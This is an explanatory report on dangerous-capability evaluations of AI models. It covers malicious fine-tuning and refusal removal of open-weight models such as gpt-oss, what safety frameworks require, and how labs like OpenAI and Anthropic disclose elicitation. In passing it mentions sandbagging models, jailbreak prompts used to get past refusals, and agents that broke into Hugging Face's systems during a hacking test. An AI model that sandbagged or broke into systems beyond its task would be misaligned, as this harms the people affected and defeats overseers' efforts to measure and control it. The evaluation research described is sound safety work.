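Here p is the chance of success on a single attempt, and α describes how far attempts differ from one another. Attempts are independent when α is 1, and the model tends to repeat its mistakes when α is lower. With α = 0.5, for example, 367 attempts are equivalent to only about 19 independent ones. The researchers estimate from the fitted curve that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set.

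How much this number matters depends on the attacker. Someone searching public source code for flaws can run hundreds of attempts in private, paying mainly for computing. Someone attacking a live system would probably set off alarms long before the 367th attempt. The estimate also extends a curve well beyond the data, since OpenAI's standard procedure used only 16 attempts per exercise.

### How much depends on o3

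OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even the tuned model was below High in both fields. This argument depends largely on the comparison with o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, so a model that does no better should also be below High.

The argument is only as reliable as the earlier judgment that o3 was below the High threshold. METR notes that o3 had beaten the expert baselines on three of OpenAI's four biology tests at the time, all but ProtocolQA. If o3 was just under the threshold, a model that roughly matches it can't be far below. Less than three weeks before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI had decided to treat ChatGPT agent as High in biology. Wallace and colleagues compared the tuned model with only one closed model, o3. Scores for ChatGPT agent on the same tests would have shown how far the tuned model was from one that OpenAI treated as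 High.

Shortly after the release, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, the first author of the password-locking study, put the chance that gpt-oss would in retrospect count as High in biology at about 25%, and the chance for o3 at 35%. He accepted that gpt-oss was little better than other open models, but he thought that the tests didn't rule out High and that OpenAI had put only low to moderate effort into elicitation. He still tentatively supported the release. He roughly estimated that it would cause about 2,000 deaths from bioterrorism in expectation, but thought it would save more lives than that over the longer term, partly because safety researchers need good open models.

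These percentages are one person's guesses, and they may be too high. Wallace and colleagues note that they measured danger only by test scores, although a model's tendency to make things up also matters. Without web access, gpt-oss-120b answered 78% of the questions wrong on one test of simple facts. A novice in a laboratory would have trouble telling which of its instructions to trust. However, browsing reduces this problem, and the tuned model could browse.

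The comparison with other open models has a different weakness, because OpenAI tuned only its own. It also tested the others mostly without browsing, although it used jailbreak prompts to get around refusals on the long-form questions. The researchers acknowledge that they underestimated what an attacker could do with the other models. This error makes the estimate of added risk more cautious. If Kimi K2 matches tuned gpt-oss without any tuning, a tuned Kimi K2 would presumably do at least as well, and gpt-oss would add even less risk than the scores suggest. The error doesn't affect whether gpt-oss reaches the High threshold, which doesn't depend on how other models perform.

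The conference version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* concludes that the release does limited net new harm. A series of releases could each meet that standard while open models as a group climbed past High, so Wallace and colleagues warn developers to consider absolute risk. Evidence that a release adds little risk therefore doesn't show that the model is below the High threshold. OpenAI has good evidence on added risk but thinner evidence on the threshold.

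The test was limited partly by its training data. The biology sets were small and covered only some of the relevant skills. The hacking set had plenty of cryptography puzzles but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. OpenAI also gave the model fairly simple tools, although other researchers have improved results with set-ups that divide work among several agents. An attacker with a seven-figure budget might well do better in all three areas. The result is best read as a limit on what strong training engineers could achieve with modest data, and it is little guide to what a group with excellent data of its own could do.

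### METR's review and the role of ProtocolQA

Before the release, OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to criticise the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. METR made 17 of the 22. It reports that OpenAI counted nine of these as adopted, although METR's own table adds up to eight.

The reviewers read an early draft of the paper and a detailed description of the training data, and saw transcripts from a tuned version of o4-mini. They could recommend only what OpenAI could do within 14 business days. METR's job was to find places where the tuning might have been too weak. It didn't test gpt-oss itself, and it offered no opinion on whether OpenAI should release the weights.

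ProtocolQA was the only one of the original four biology tests on which o3 still scored below the experts, so a few more points on it could have changed the classification of o3 and of any similar model. This made it the obvious test to examine, and METR asked for further checks on it and for training data that resembled it more closely. The checks mattered because an earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated the models' performance. OpenAI corrected the test and ran it again on every model. To meet the second request, it added the protocols with errors inserted by o3 to the training data.

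METR was thus recommending task-specific tuning aimed at the test most likely to decide the outcome. This was good advice for a rule-out claim, though it would have weakened a rule-in claim. After training on the closest material OpenAI could produce in a few weeks, the model still scored below even the median expert's 42%, which is the study's strongest evidence that gpt-oss was below High.

One recommendation, by contrast, was to drop ProtocolQA from the assessment because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI refused, saying the test measures something its other tests miss. Without ProtocolQA, the case that o3 and gpt-oss were below High would have depended mainly on TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI introduced in this study. Both models also scored below the expert line on that test, but the line comes from only 12 experts, so it is roughly the third-best score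 among them. With 52 questions, the standard error of a model's score near the line is almost 7 points.

OpenAI later treated GPT-5.6 as High even though, like gpt-oss, it scored below the expert line on ProtocolQA. A low ProtocolQA score evidently isn't enough to keep a model below High. The GPT-5.6 decision is compatible with the gpt-oss one, because GPT-5.6 had crossed the line on TroubleshootingBench and gpt-oss had not.

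Outsiders can't tell what results would lead OpenAI to classify a model as High. METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria, including which expert baselines a model has to exceed. OpenAI first replied that it decides through a "holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't share them or explain how it had chosen them. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of its six most urgent recommendations and only partly addressed this one.

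The review also shows the limits of an outside check under a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's text before publication. METR reports that it didn't change its conclusions but did remove a comparison of what the published paper and an earlier draft said about these thresholds, because OpenAI considers drafts confidential. The public therefore knows rather little about how high the tuned model would have had to score, though it knows a good deal about how OpenAI tuned it.

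### Tests that remove only the refusals

OpenAI's second stage was unusual. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, a FAR.AI project by Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, uses only the simpler step of removing a model's safeguards and testing it again. It defines the safety gap as the difference in dangerous ability between a model with its safeguards and the same model after their removal. The team measured the gap in biology, chemistry and hacking for the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, which range from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, and found that it grew with model size.

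This is roughly what we would expect if refusals lower the scores of large and small models alike while the underlying ability grows with size. Judging a large open model by its behaviour as released may therefore underestimate what it can do. The safety gap is also only a lower bound on what an attacker could gain, because it leaves out anything the attacker could teach the model.

For gpt-oss, the difference between the two approaches would have been small. In biology, the browsing tool and the removal of refusals accounted for most of the improvement. In hacking, the difference would have been about zero, since the model never refused and the second stage added almost nothing. These results don't necessarily justify skipping the second stage, because OpenAI had to run it to learn how little it added, and the model had already had a great deal of reinforcement learning. A model with less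 reinforcement learning could gain more from the second stage.

### Open-weight releases in 2026

There is still no standard version of such a test, and developers have used different methods. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats malicious fine-tuning as a necessary part of worst-case assessment for open models, but describes rigorously estimating that worst case as an unsolved problem.

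Thinking Machines, an American AI company, repeated the first of OpenAI's stages. In July 2026 it released Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters, and it has since released a smaller version. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a post by the company, describes how it tuned both models to comply with harmful requests and then tested them on biology, chemistry and hacking. It found that the tuned models provided no new help and were comparable to existing open models. FAR.AI separately tested Inkling for dangerous knowledge in these fields. Thinking Machines credits OpenAI with the framework but describes no training in biology or hacking. Neither the post nor the *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives the tuned models' scores.

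The decision may still have been right. Thinking Machines mainly asked whether Inkling would add to the risk from models that people could already download, and it notes that some of those were as strong or stronger. Inkling is also harder to misuse than gpt-oss in one respect, because even its compressed version needs at least four high-end chips to run. But without scores, nobody outside the company can tell how close the tuned models came to a dangerous level. A test that removes only refusals also can't show what the models would have learned from a few weeks of training on laboratory protocols.

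Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is the more worrying case. The company launched it in August 2026 and, as TechNode reported in *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026), planned to hold back the weights for two weeks for additional safety evaluation. According to Tse and colleagues, security partners that Z.ai had vetted tested the model before the wider release. The *GLM-5.3* page includes no test of a version tuned to be more dangerous, though Z.ai may have run one without publishing it. Three months after the launch, Z.ai and Concordia AI co-wrote the framework, in which they describe worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary step before an open-weight release.

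Removing refusals would have revealed little about a model of this kind. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, refused none of the hacking or biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. If GLM-5.3 behaves the same way, its score as released is already close to a helpful-only score, and only further training in the dangerous field could show how much capability an attacker might add.

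The GLM models also provide some evidence of how much further training can improve a model. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes all of GLM-5.3's improvement to later training, which focused on coding and long tasks. The company writes that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as it increased this training.

| Hacking benchmark | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
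| CyberGym, on finding flaws | 77.2 | 84.5 |
| ExploitBench, on exploiting them | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved out of 869 with a two-hour limit | 29 | 105 |

OpenAI's 264 exercises had barely improved gpt-oss. The two results are consistent if the main obstacle was a lack of general skill at long tasks, as Wallace and colleagues concluded. Large-scale training in software work can apparently teach that skill, but practice on hacking puzzles doesn't. In that case, OpenAI may have trained the wrong ability in its hacking test, and an attacker would have done better to train gpt-oss on software work.

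Training on Z.ai's scale is probably beyond the attacker OpenAI had in mind, but a company could download open weights, train them on that scale for an ordinary commercial purpose and publish the result. METR mentions a similar possibility, in which a biology start-up retrains gpt-oss extensively and releases the new weights, and notes that OpenAI's threat model left it out. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes Chinese developers tuning their open models to be better at hacking, which Z.ai presents as a benefit to defenders. A rule-out claim for a model's weights could therefore fail without any malicious fine-tuning.

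## What safety frameworks, regulators and evaluators ask for

A company that publishes a model's weights can't know what other people will train the model to do. Its safety framework and, increasingly, the law determine how much of that retraining it has to anticipate in its own tests. Most of the documents call for strong elicitation but are much vaguer about what follows if a model passes a dangerous-capability test only after its developer has tuned it on the benchmark's training split.

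### OpenAI's promise to test tuned models

OpenAI once promised more tuning than it does now. In the beta version of its framework, dated December 18, 2023, OpenAI (2023) promised to test "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector", with no safeguards in place, as well as base models with carefully written prompts. A misuse vector is a way of causing harm, such as hacking. The company wanted to know the worst case for each kind of risk, and preparing a model for one field might bring out more ability there than general testing would. It planned to repeat the tests before, during and after training, and whenever effective compute, a measure of training effort that accounts for better methods, had more than doubled.

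The beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gave each model two risk ratings, one without safeguards and one with them. Results from tuned versions counted toward the rating without safeguards, which guided how well OpenAI had to protect the model from theft. OpenAI could release a model only if its rating with safeguards was medium or lower on a four-step scale. If a model passed a dangerous-capability test only after tuning, the result would therefore have counted mainly as a reason to guard the weights. This was sensible, because a thief with the weights can tune the model and an ordinary chatbot user can't.

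OpenAI did not specify what data to train the tuned versions on. Its wording allowed training on a benchmark's own split or on any other data relevant to the harm.

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced this promise with a rule that depends on the attacker's access. Its tests should approximate the most the attacker in the threat model could get out of the model, with the best settings and tools and hardly any refusals. Testers should adapt the tests to the expected access, "e.g. doing finetuning if the weights will be released". Under this rule OpenAI had good reason to tune gpt-oss, but it has no clear duty to tune a model it offers only through its own servers.

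For an open-weight model, a pass after tuning is evidence that the model has crossed the threshold. The Safety Advisory Group still has to judge how strong that evidence is, and OpenAI tells it to consider how robust the testing method was. An objection about training on the benchmark's own split would bear on that robustness. For a closed model, OpenAI doesn't have to find out whether tuning would produce a pass.

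Models that customers can fine-tune fall in between. OpenAI lists enabling fine-tuning on an existing model among the changes that can make a new assessment necessary. Matching an attacker's access in that assessment would mean tuning the model as a customer could, through the same filters, though OpenAI doesn't say so. When OpenAI itself fine-tunes a model it has already judged to be below High, the new version ordinarily needs no further safety measures unless there is reason to expect a significant jump in ability. That presumption would have been reasonable for gpt-oss, which gained little from practice on hacking exercises, but not for GLM-5.3, because further training on the same base model more than doubled its score on one hacking benchmark.

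The 2025 rule also leaves a gap in security. A model must have OpenAI's High standard of security if it reaches High. Suppose a closed model is below High as it stands but would reach High after tuning. OpenAI would test it without tuning and classify it as below High, so the framework wouldn't require that standard, even though someone who stole the model could tune it. OpenAI may well protect all its leading models to that standard anyway. The beta didn't rely on that voluntary protection, because the tuned score helped set the level of security.

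OpenAI also says it wants tests with "high precision and high recall". Precision is the share of flagged models that have the dangerous ability, and recall is the share of models with the ability that are flagged. In the invented example of 100 models, tuning raised recall from 70% to 95% but lowered precision from 64% to 37%. A developer that wants both has to decide how much of one to give up for the other, and OpenAI hasn't published such a decision.

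### Adler's case and the replies to it

In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, made the best-known case that companies should train separate copies of their models to be as good as possible at a particular dangerous task, and test those copies too. OpenAI was the only company that had committed to this. Adler called its vision laudable but couldn't tell from its public reports whether it was keeping the commitment.

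When the 2025 framework came out, Adler accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). Goldman and Kahn summarise his complaint as saying that OpenAI no longer requires safety tests of fine-tuned models. That is slightly too broad, given the exception for released weights, but it is accurate for nearly all of OpenAI's leading models. Adler was happy with the update overall. According to CyberScoop, he also accepted that people could disagree about whether testing fine-tuned models is necessary, and that dropping a commitment is better than keeping it and not following it. He wanted OpenAI to be clearer that it had weakened its commitments.

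Cost is the most practical reason for a narrower duty. The Decoder lists custom datasets, fine-tuning and outside experts among the expenses, and cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had run such tests only on older, less capable models. Good data can also be hard to get. When METR (2025) reviewed the tuning of gpt-oss, it had to make recommendations that were feasible with data OpenAI could obtain.

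The work also grows with the number of releases. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI says that it now releases models more often and needs automated tests that can keep up, supplemented by "periodic deeper dives". Tuning every new model separately for biology and hacking would be hard to fit into that schedule.

This is a good argument against tuning every release, but OpenAI could still tune one model in each generation, or any model whose score without tuning comes close to an indicative threshold. It wouldn't have to change the framework, because the Safety Advisory Group can already ask for any further investigation. A tuned test would be least useful for a model that scores far below every threshold and closely resembles one that has already gained little from tuning.

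Closed weights are a stronger reason for a lighter test, because they keep users from tuning the model themselves. Adler's best reply is that someone could steal the weights, or the company could later decide to sell fine-tuning. How much this matters depends on the company's security, which outsiders can't easily check. But a company that relies on secure weights to justify a lighter test should at least set its security level on the assumption that a thief would tune the model.

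A third reason for leaving out tuning is that few attackers could match a developer's engineers, computing power and private data. The 2025 rule sensibly ties the tests to the attacker in the threat model, but this works only if the company states what resources that attacker has. OpenAI did so for gpt-oss, and a similar description for its closed models would show whether it left out tuning by considered choice or just to save resources.

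One reader of Adler's essay objected that the most capable version of a model doesn't yet exist at release, partly because people keep building better scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. Adler agreed that scaffolding matters, but answered that companies sometimes already have specialised internal versions and don't seem to test even those. Testing them is a smaller demand and hard to refuse, because the company has already paid for the training.

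Another reader, who helped start work on dangerous-capability tests in 2022, recalled telling colleagues that the tests would be "worse than useless" if fine-tuning never became an important part of them. That goes too far, because in the invented example, when a model failed the test without tuning, the chance that it was dangerous still fell from 20% to 7.7%. The tests would do harm only if people mistook that 7.7% for the 2.0% chance that would remain if the model failed after tuning.

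### What a pass establishes

OpenAI came closest to settling the status of a pass in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on May 28, 2026 and written largely for regulators (OpenAI, 2026). The document explains how the company meets its obligations under California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. It describes the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of OpenAI's approach. It also sorts risks into tiers, and in biology and hacking the second and third tiers correspond closely to the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical levels.

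According to OpenAI, failing certain evaluations is evidence that a model is still below the next threshold, but passing them doesn't prove that the model has crossed it. By that standard, no pass on such a test counts as crossing the threshold, whether or not the model was tuned on a training split. The company looks for further evidence, such as attempts by human experts to draw out the ability, consultations and expensive studies by outside evaluators.

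In the same section, however, OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had, even without direct evidence. If OpenAI had been relying on a low score to rule out a crossing, a pass after task-specific tuning would remove that support. The company might apply the stronger safeguards as a precaution, even though the pass wouldn't prove that the model had crossed the threshold.

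The policy is prudent, but it gives developers a poor incentive. A company that tunes its models thoroughly before testing will find dangerous capabilities hard to rule out in more of them, and will have to pay for more safeguards. A competitor that tests the same models without tuning can rule those capabilities out and release the models sooner. The policy's strictness therefore depends on how thoroughly developers elicit capabilities, but the document's passages on evaluation don't mention fine-tuning.

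In both frameworks, OpenAI calls the result of a one-time elicitation a lower bound on what the model might do in real use. Taken literally, this would mean that no test result could rule out a capability. GPT-5.6 scored 43.5% on errors in published protocols, for example, but it might be able to reach the 54% line with better elicitation. To rule out a capability, a developer has to assume that better elicitation would raise the score by no more than a certain amount.

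OpenAI promises "appropriate safety margins" without giving their size. No single number would suit every model. In the experiments described above, the gains from tuning ranged from almost nothing, for gpt-oss on professional hacking exercises, to about 35 points, for a sandbagging model that had practised on one solved exercise. A ten-point margin would have been more than enough for gpt-oss but far too small for the sandbagging model. A developer could base the margin on the gains it has measured in similar models on the same kind of test, though it would have to tune some of those models first.

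### Astra, the model OpenAI could not rule out

OpenAI applied the precautionary rule most visibly in August 2026. Tests over a few days had shown large advances in coding and hacking by Astra, a then-unreleased model. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. It cited preliminary evaluations and expert assessments but gave no score or cutoff.

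OpenAI acted before any finding that Astra had reached the level. It paused internal work with the model wherever that work didn't meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring all the model's use as an agent, including in training. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026), OpenAI also reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It attributed the slowdown both to Astra and to an earlier incident in which its AI agents, while taking a hacking test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The monitoring was adding roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

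Those burdens are a reason to care about false alarms. If tuning has made a model so familiar with a benchmark that its developer can no longer rule out that it has crossed a threshold, the developer may delay months of work over a danger that doesn't exist. But a few weeks of delay would be worthwhile if the danger were real, as OpenAI decided it was in this case.

On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold, having earlier said it could not rule this out. The change shows that a benchmark score may contribute little to a claim that a model meets a threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known software flaws. Because of concerns about contamination, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6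 Sol, and in the process it found and used two previously unreported flaws.

Twenty tasks are too few for a precise score. If a model succeeds on about half of them, the standard error is 11 percentage points. OpenAI then had experts test Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. These two flaws are more persuasive than the success rate because Astra could not have memorised them.

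This evidence is close to what the threshold describes, so it depends much less on extrapolation from a benchmark. OpenAI still had to use some judgment, because the definition of Critical refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems" and the company's announcement describes expert-led tests on two. The announcement doesn't mention tuning Astra for any of the tests. If OpenAI had tested a tuned copy, the discovery of real, unreported flaws would still have been strong evidence of that copy's ability. But OpenAI would have needed to repeat the work with the version it planned to release before deciding what a user could do with it.

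The wording of the threshold mattered too, since changing a few words in a definition can reclassify a model just as a few points gained from tuning can. In the 2023 beta, one of the two ways to reach Critical was to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects". The 2025 version required this only for many critical systems, which fits Astra's results far better. The results might also have met the beta's other condition, that a model could plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal, but the published results on individual systems are weaker evidence for that.

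In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it would update the framework before any model reached Critical, and that it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards for that level. On August 18, 2026, when Astra was already suspected of having reached Critical, OpenAI was still promising to "evolve" the framework. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened the safeguards, then released the model on September 3.

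OpenAI's later plans concentrate on safeguards. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, proposes structured, evidence-based arguments about risk before any large reinforcement-learning run continues, and reports that OpenAI is working on a framework to codify the practice. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, covers containing models during research, testing their alignment before staff use them and preventing misuse after release. A requirement to argue the case before each run could eventually cover tests of models tuned for specific tasks, because someone would have to explain why the evidence is good enough, and an untested assumption about what tuning might add would be an obvious weakness.

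### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

Other companies share OpenAI's general aim. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists full capability elicitation as a common feature of these policies, and describes it as an intention not to underestimate what a model can do. That is a reason to tune models, at least where an attacker could do the same. But it guards only against underestimation, and a company could follow it faithfully while greatly overestimating its models.

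Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to be more specific than OpenAI's framework about the minimum tuning for evaluations. Version 2, from October 2024, called for testing models without safety training and considering what a realistic attacker could add with scaffolding, expert prompting and fine-tuning. At the least, Anthropic would tune a model to follow instructions, use tools and avoid refusing. Hardly anyone disputes these kinds of tuning, but training on a benchmark's training split goes well beyond them. The policy had no rule for how to count a pass that depended on such training. Its reasoning suggests that the pass should count if a realistic attacker could have done something similar.

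In 2026, version 3 of Anthropic's policy moved from fixed evaluations towards risk reports, in which the company argues from the evidence as a whole how dangerous its models are. The policy had reached version 3.4 by July. This approach suits ambiguous scores from tuned models, because the company can explain how much of a gain it attributes to hidden ability and how much to practice on the test. But if it hasn't decided in advance how much a tuned model's pass matters, it can also find reasons afterwards to discount a pass it would rather not accept. METR had a similar worry about OpenAI's "holistic process" for gpt-oss. A company could avoid much of this problem, without returning to a rigid cutoff, by stating in advance which result would change its conclusion.

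The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework relies on early warning tests with alert thresholds. An alert means that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests, so a model that passes a test after tuning could reasonably trigger an alert without being counted as having reached that level. The company aims to test models with scaffolding and other additions, so that the tests also cover systems people are likely to build from them. Fine-tuning could be one of those additions, but the passage describing them doesn't mention it.

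Meta's framework from the same month starts from the outcome, and a model reaches its highest level of risk if it would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of the catastrophic scenarios the company has described. A tuned model passing a capability test wouldn't be enough to show this if an attacker could get the same result from another available model. Like the comparison between gpt-oss and its rivals, this standard measures only what a release adds, so it would also miss a gradual rise in danger across many releases.

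### Rules in California, Europe and Washington

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, legally requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them (Fortune, 2026). A month later, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company rated High in cybersecurity. Whether or not the accusation is correct, it shows that some critics now treat these frameworks as binding.

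Whether a pass by a tuned model counts in California therefore depends largely on what each developer has written. This makes a company's promises more valuable, but it also makes vague promises safer for the company than precise ones. If the wording of OpenAI's 2023 beta framework were still in force, failing to test a tuned version for each misuse vector could have become a legal problem, whereas a promise to use appropriate methods is much harder to break.

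Enforcement may also depend on which document contains the promise. OpenAI designates the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under the California law, and says the Preparedness Framework covers practices that may go beyond legal requirements. The clause about fine-tuning models before releasing their weights is in the Preparedness Framework. A regulator who wanted to enforce it might first have to show that a promise outside the designated document is binding. OpenAI could remove this doubt by copying the clause into the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

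The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, is more explicit about method. Appendix 3 of its safety and security chapter calls for state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises the risk of underestimating a model, and gives fine-tuning as one example. Signatories must at least match the elicitation that relevant misusers could realistically do. If those misusers could get the weights and train the model on similar tasks, a company would have trouble justifying a test that left out such training.

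A model can pass an evaluation after tuning without having crossed the capability threshold. The appendix also requires evaluations to be valid outside the test environment, and a score that comes from familiarity with a benchmark's style would fail this requirement. The company has to show how much of the gain would carry over to the real task. One way to do this would be to test the model on a second set of questions by different writers.

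The code also asks companies to leave a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, partly to allow for weak elicitation and for improvements after the test. This is presumably why OpenAI mentions margins in the document it wrote to comply with the code. The code doesn't set a figure for the margin either, so two signatories could get identical scores, apply different margins and reach opposite conclusions.

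Guidance on benchmark evaluation from NIST, the US standards agency, is voluntary and sets no dangerous-capability thresholds. It can help a developer run and report a test well, but the developer still has to decide whether a score from a model tuned for the task counts toward a threshold.

### METR's two cutoffs

METR uses two cutoffs. The tuned score is the right one to compare with the lower cutoff, the early warning threshold, because METR's template for developers expects serious fine-tuning before a developer claims to have ruled out a dangerous capability. METR's elicitation guidelines also support this comparison, since they discount failures that a tester could easily have fixed.

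A tuned model's score can be compared with the higher cutoff, the hazardous capability indicator, only if the developer set that cutoff with the same tuning in mind. Suppose the early warning threshold is 50%, the indicator is 70%, and the developer tunes three models on a benchmark's training split.

| Invented model | Score before tuning | Score after tuning | Rule-out claim | Rule-in claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
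| A | 35% | 45% | Supported | Not supported |
| B | 45% | 60% | Not supported | Not supported |
| C | 55% | 75% | Not supported | Supported only if the 70% allows for similar tuning |

Model B is the case where a single cutoff works badly. The developer could have ruled out dangerous capability before tuning but can't afterwards, though it also has no good reason to say the model is dangerous. The developer needs other evidence, such as a practical study with novices, or it can apply the safeguards as a precaution, as OpenAI did with Astra.

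The distance between the cutoffs can also leave room for later progress. If a developer expects better tools and tuning methods to add up to 15 points before it next tests the model, the early warning threshold should be at least 15 points below the indicator. The 20-point gap in the example would leave five points for noise. But on a 60-question test, a score near 50% has a standard error of more than six points, so the developer would need a wider gap or more questions.

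## What developers and outside evaluators disclose about tuning

Outsiders need to know how a developer prepared a model before they can compare its score with the right cutoff, but developers often publish the score in a system card without saying how they prepared the model. The best-known dispute over such an omission arose in December 2024 and involved a benchmark unrelated to dangerous capabilities.

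### The o3 result on ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles on coloured grids, each with its own rule, designed to measure how well a system adapts to tasks it has never seen. Language models did badly on it for years; GPT-4o solved 5%. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, reported in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 75.7% of 100 unpublished puzzles within the leaderboard's $10,000 cost limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing.

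ARC Prize tested OpenAI's o3 on its ARC-AGI benchmark and labelled the model "tuned". According to its note on the label, OpenAI had trained o3 on 75% of the benchmark's public training set, or about 300 puzzles, and had given no further details. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so it couldn't tell how much the puzzles had helped.

Some readers took the label to mean that OpenAI had built a special copy of o3 for the benchmark. OpenAI staff replied that the puzzles were a tiny fraction of o3's training data, and that the company had used the same general model for all its o3 tests, with no extra fine-tuning for this one. François Chollet, the benchmark's creator, added that the public training set is meant for training models. On this account, o3's training was closer to the preparation that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied than to tuning a copy for a single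 test.

The reply didn't establish how much training on the puzzles helped o3, because even a tiny share of the training data can have a large effect. Some password-locked models, for example, recovered most of a hidden skill from one demonstration. It was also unclear from the reply whether o3 had only been shown the puzzles with their solutions or had practised solving them through reinforcement learning.

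Four months later, ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reported that the released version of o3 scored 41% on the low reasoning setting and 53% on the medium one. OpenAI said it had not trained this version directly on the benchmark. Besides the lack of direct training on the 300 puzzles, four other changes could have contributed to the drop of almost 23 points from 75.7%. The released o3 was a different model, it could handle images, OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products, and it had less computing time per puzzle. Computing time might explain much of the drop, since extra computing had added 12 points in December. The released o3's training data also probably included some of the puzzles from the web.

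Missing answers account for a small part of the drop. On the medium setting, o3 failed to return seven of the 100 answers, and ARC Prize counted them as wrong. If all seven had been right, the score would have been 60%. On the high setting, o3 returned only 37 answers, too few for an official score.

To isolate the effect of tuning, OpenAI could, for example, have tuned the released o3 on the 300 puzzles and scored the tuned and untuned versions with the same computing time. The disclosure was also ambiguous. In its April post, ARC Prize wrote that the early o3's training had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, which, taken literally, could include puzzles meant for scoring. ARC Prize probably meant the public training set, but someone who read only the later post couldn't have known.

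### What eight developers reported in 2025

The note on o3 at least named the training data. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, used the elicitation standard in the EU's code of practice to compare what eight developers had disclosed about elicitation for their leading models.

| Developer and model | Extra computing or attempts | Tools, scaffolding and prompting | Custom training |
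|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Reported for weapons, hacking and alignment tests | Reported for weapons and hacking tests | Helpful-only versions in weapons tests |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Reported for hacking and self-improvement tests | Tools reported for hacking tests; the rest "where relevant" | Helpful-only versions and the like, "where relevant" |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Up to 50 attempts at a task | Reported for several fields | None listed |
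| Meta, Llama 4 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| xAI, Grok-4 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen3-Max | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The five developers with nothing listed may have done elicitation work without publishing it. An account of what tuning adds would have been most useful for three of their models, Llama 4, R1 and GLM-4.6, because the weights are public.

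The comparison names only one kind of custom training, which removes refusals. It lists no model that a developer had trained on tasks like those in a dangerous-capability test. The Future of Life Institute noted that OpenAI didn't specify which tests had used custom training, so readers couldn't tell whether a model with a low score on one test had still been refusing some of the questions. The comparison did not include gpt-oss, an open-weight model that OpenAI had tuned and described at length a few months earlier.

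### System cards in 2026

Anthropic now gives much more detail about individual tests. Its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that Fable has safeguards and Mythos doesn't, and that Anthropic chose which to test depending on the question each test was meant to answer. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the next version.

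Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns helping people with basic technical training make known weapons, and CB-2 concerns replacing the rare experts needed to develop new ones. Mythos 5.1 underwent automated biology tests.

| Test | Threshold | Version tested | Result | Score that Anthropic treats as notable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | CB-1 | Final or earlier helpful-only | 0.81 and 0.87 | Above 0.80 |
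| Virology questions with images | CB-1 | Final or earlier helpful-only | 0.58 | 0.221, the experts' average |
| Test involving DNA synthesis screening | CB-1 | Final or earlier helpful-only | All criteria met for 1 of 10 targets | All 10 targets with at least one method |
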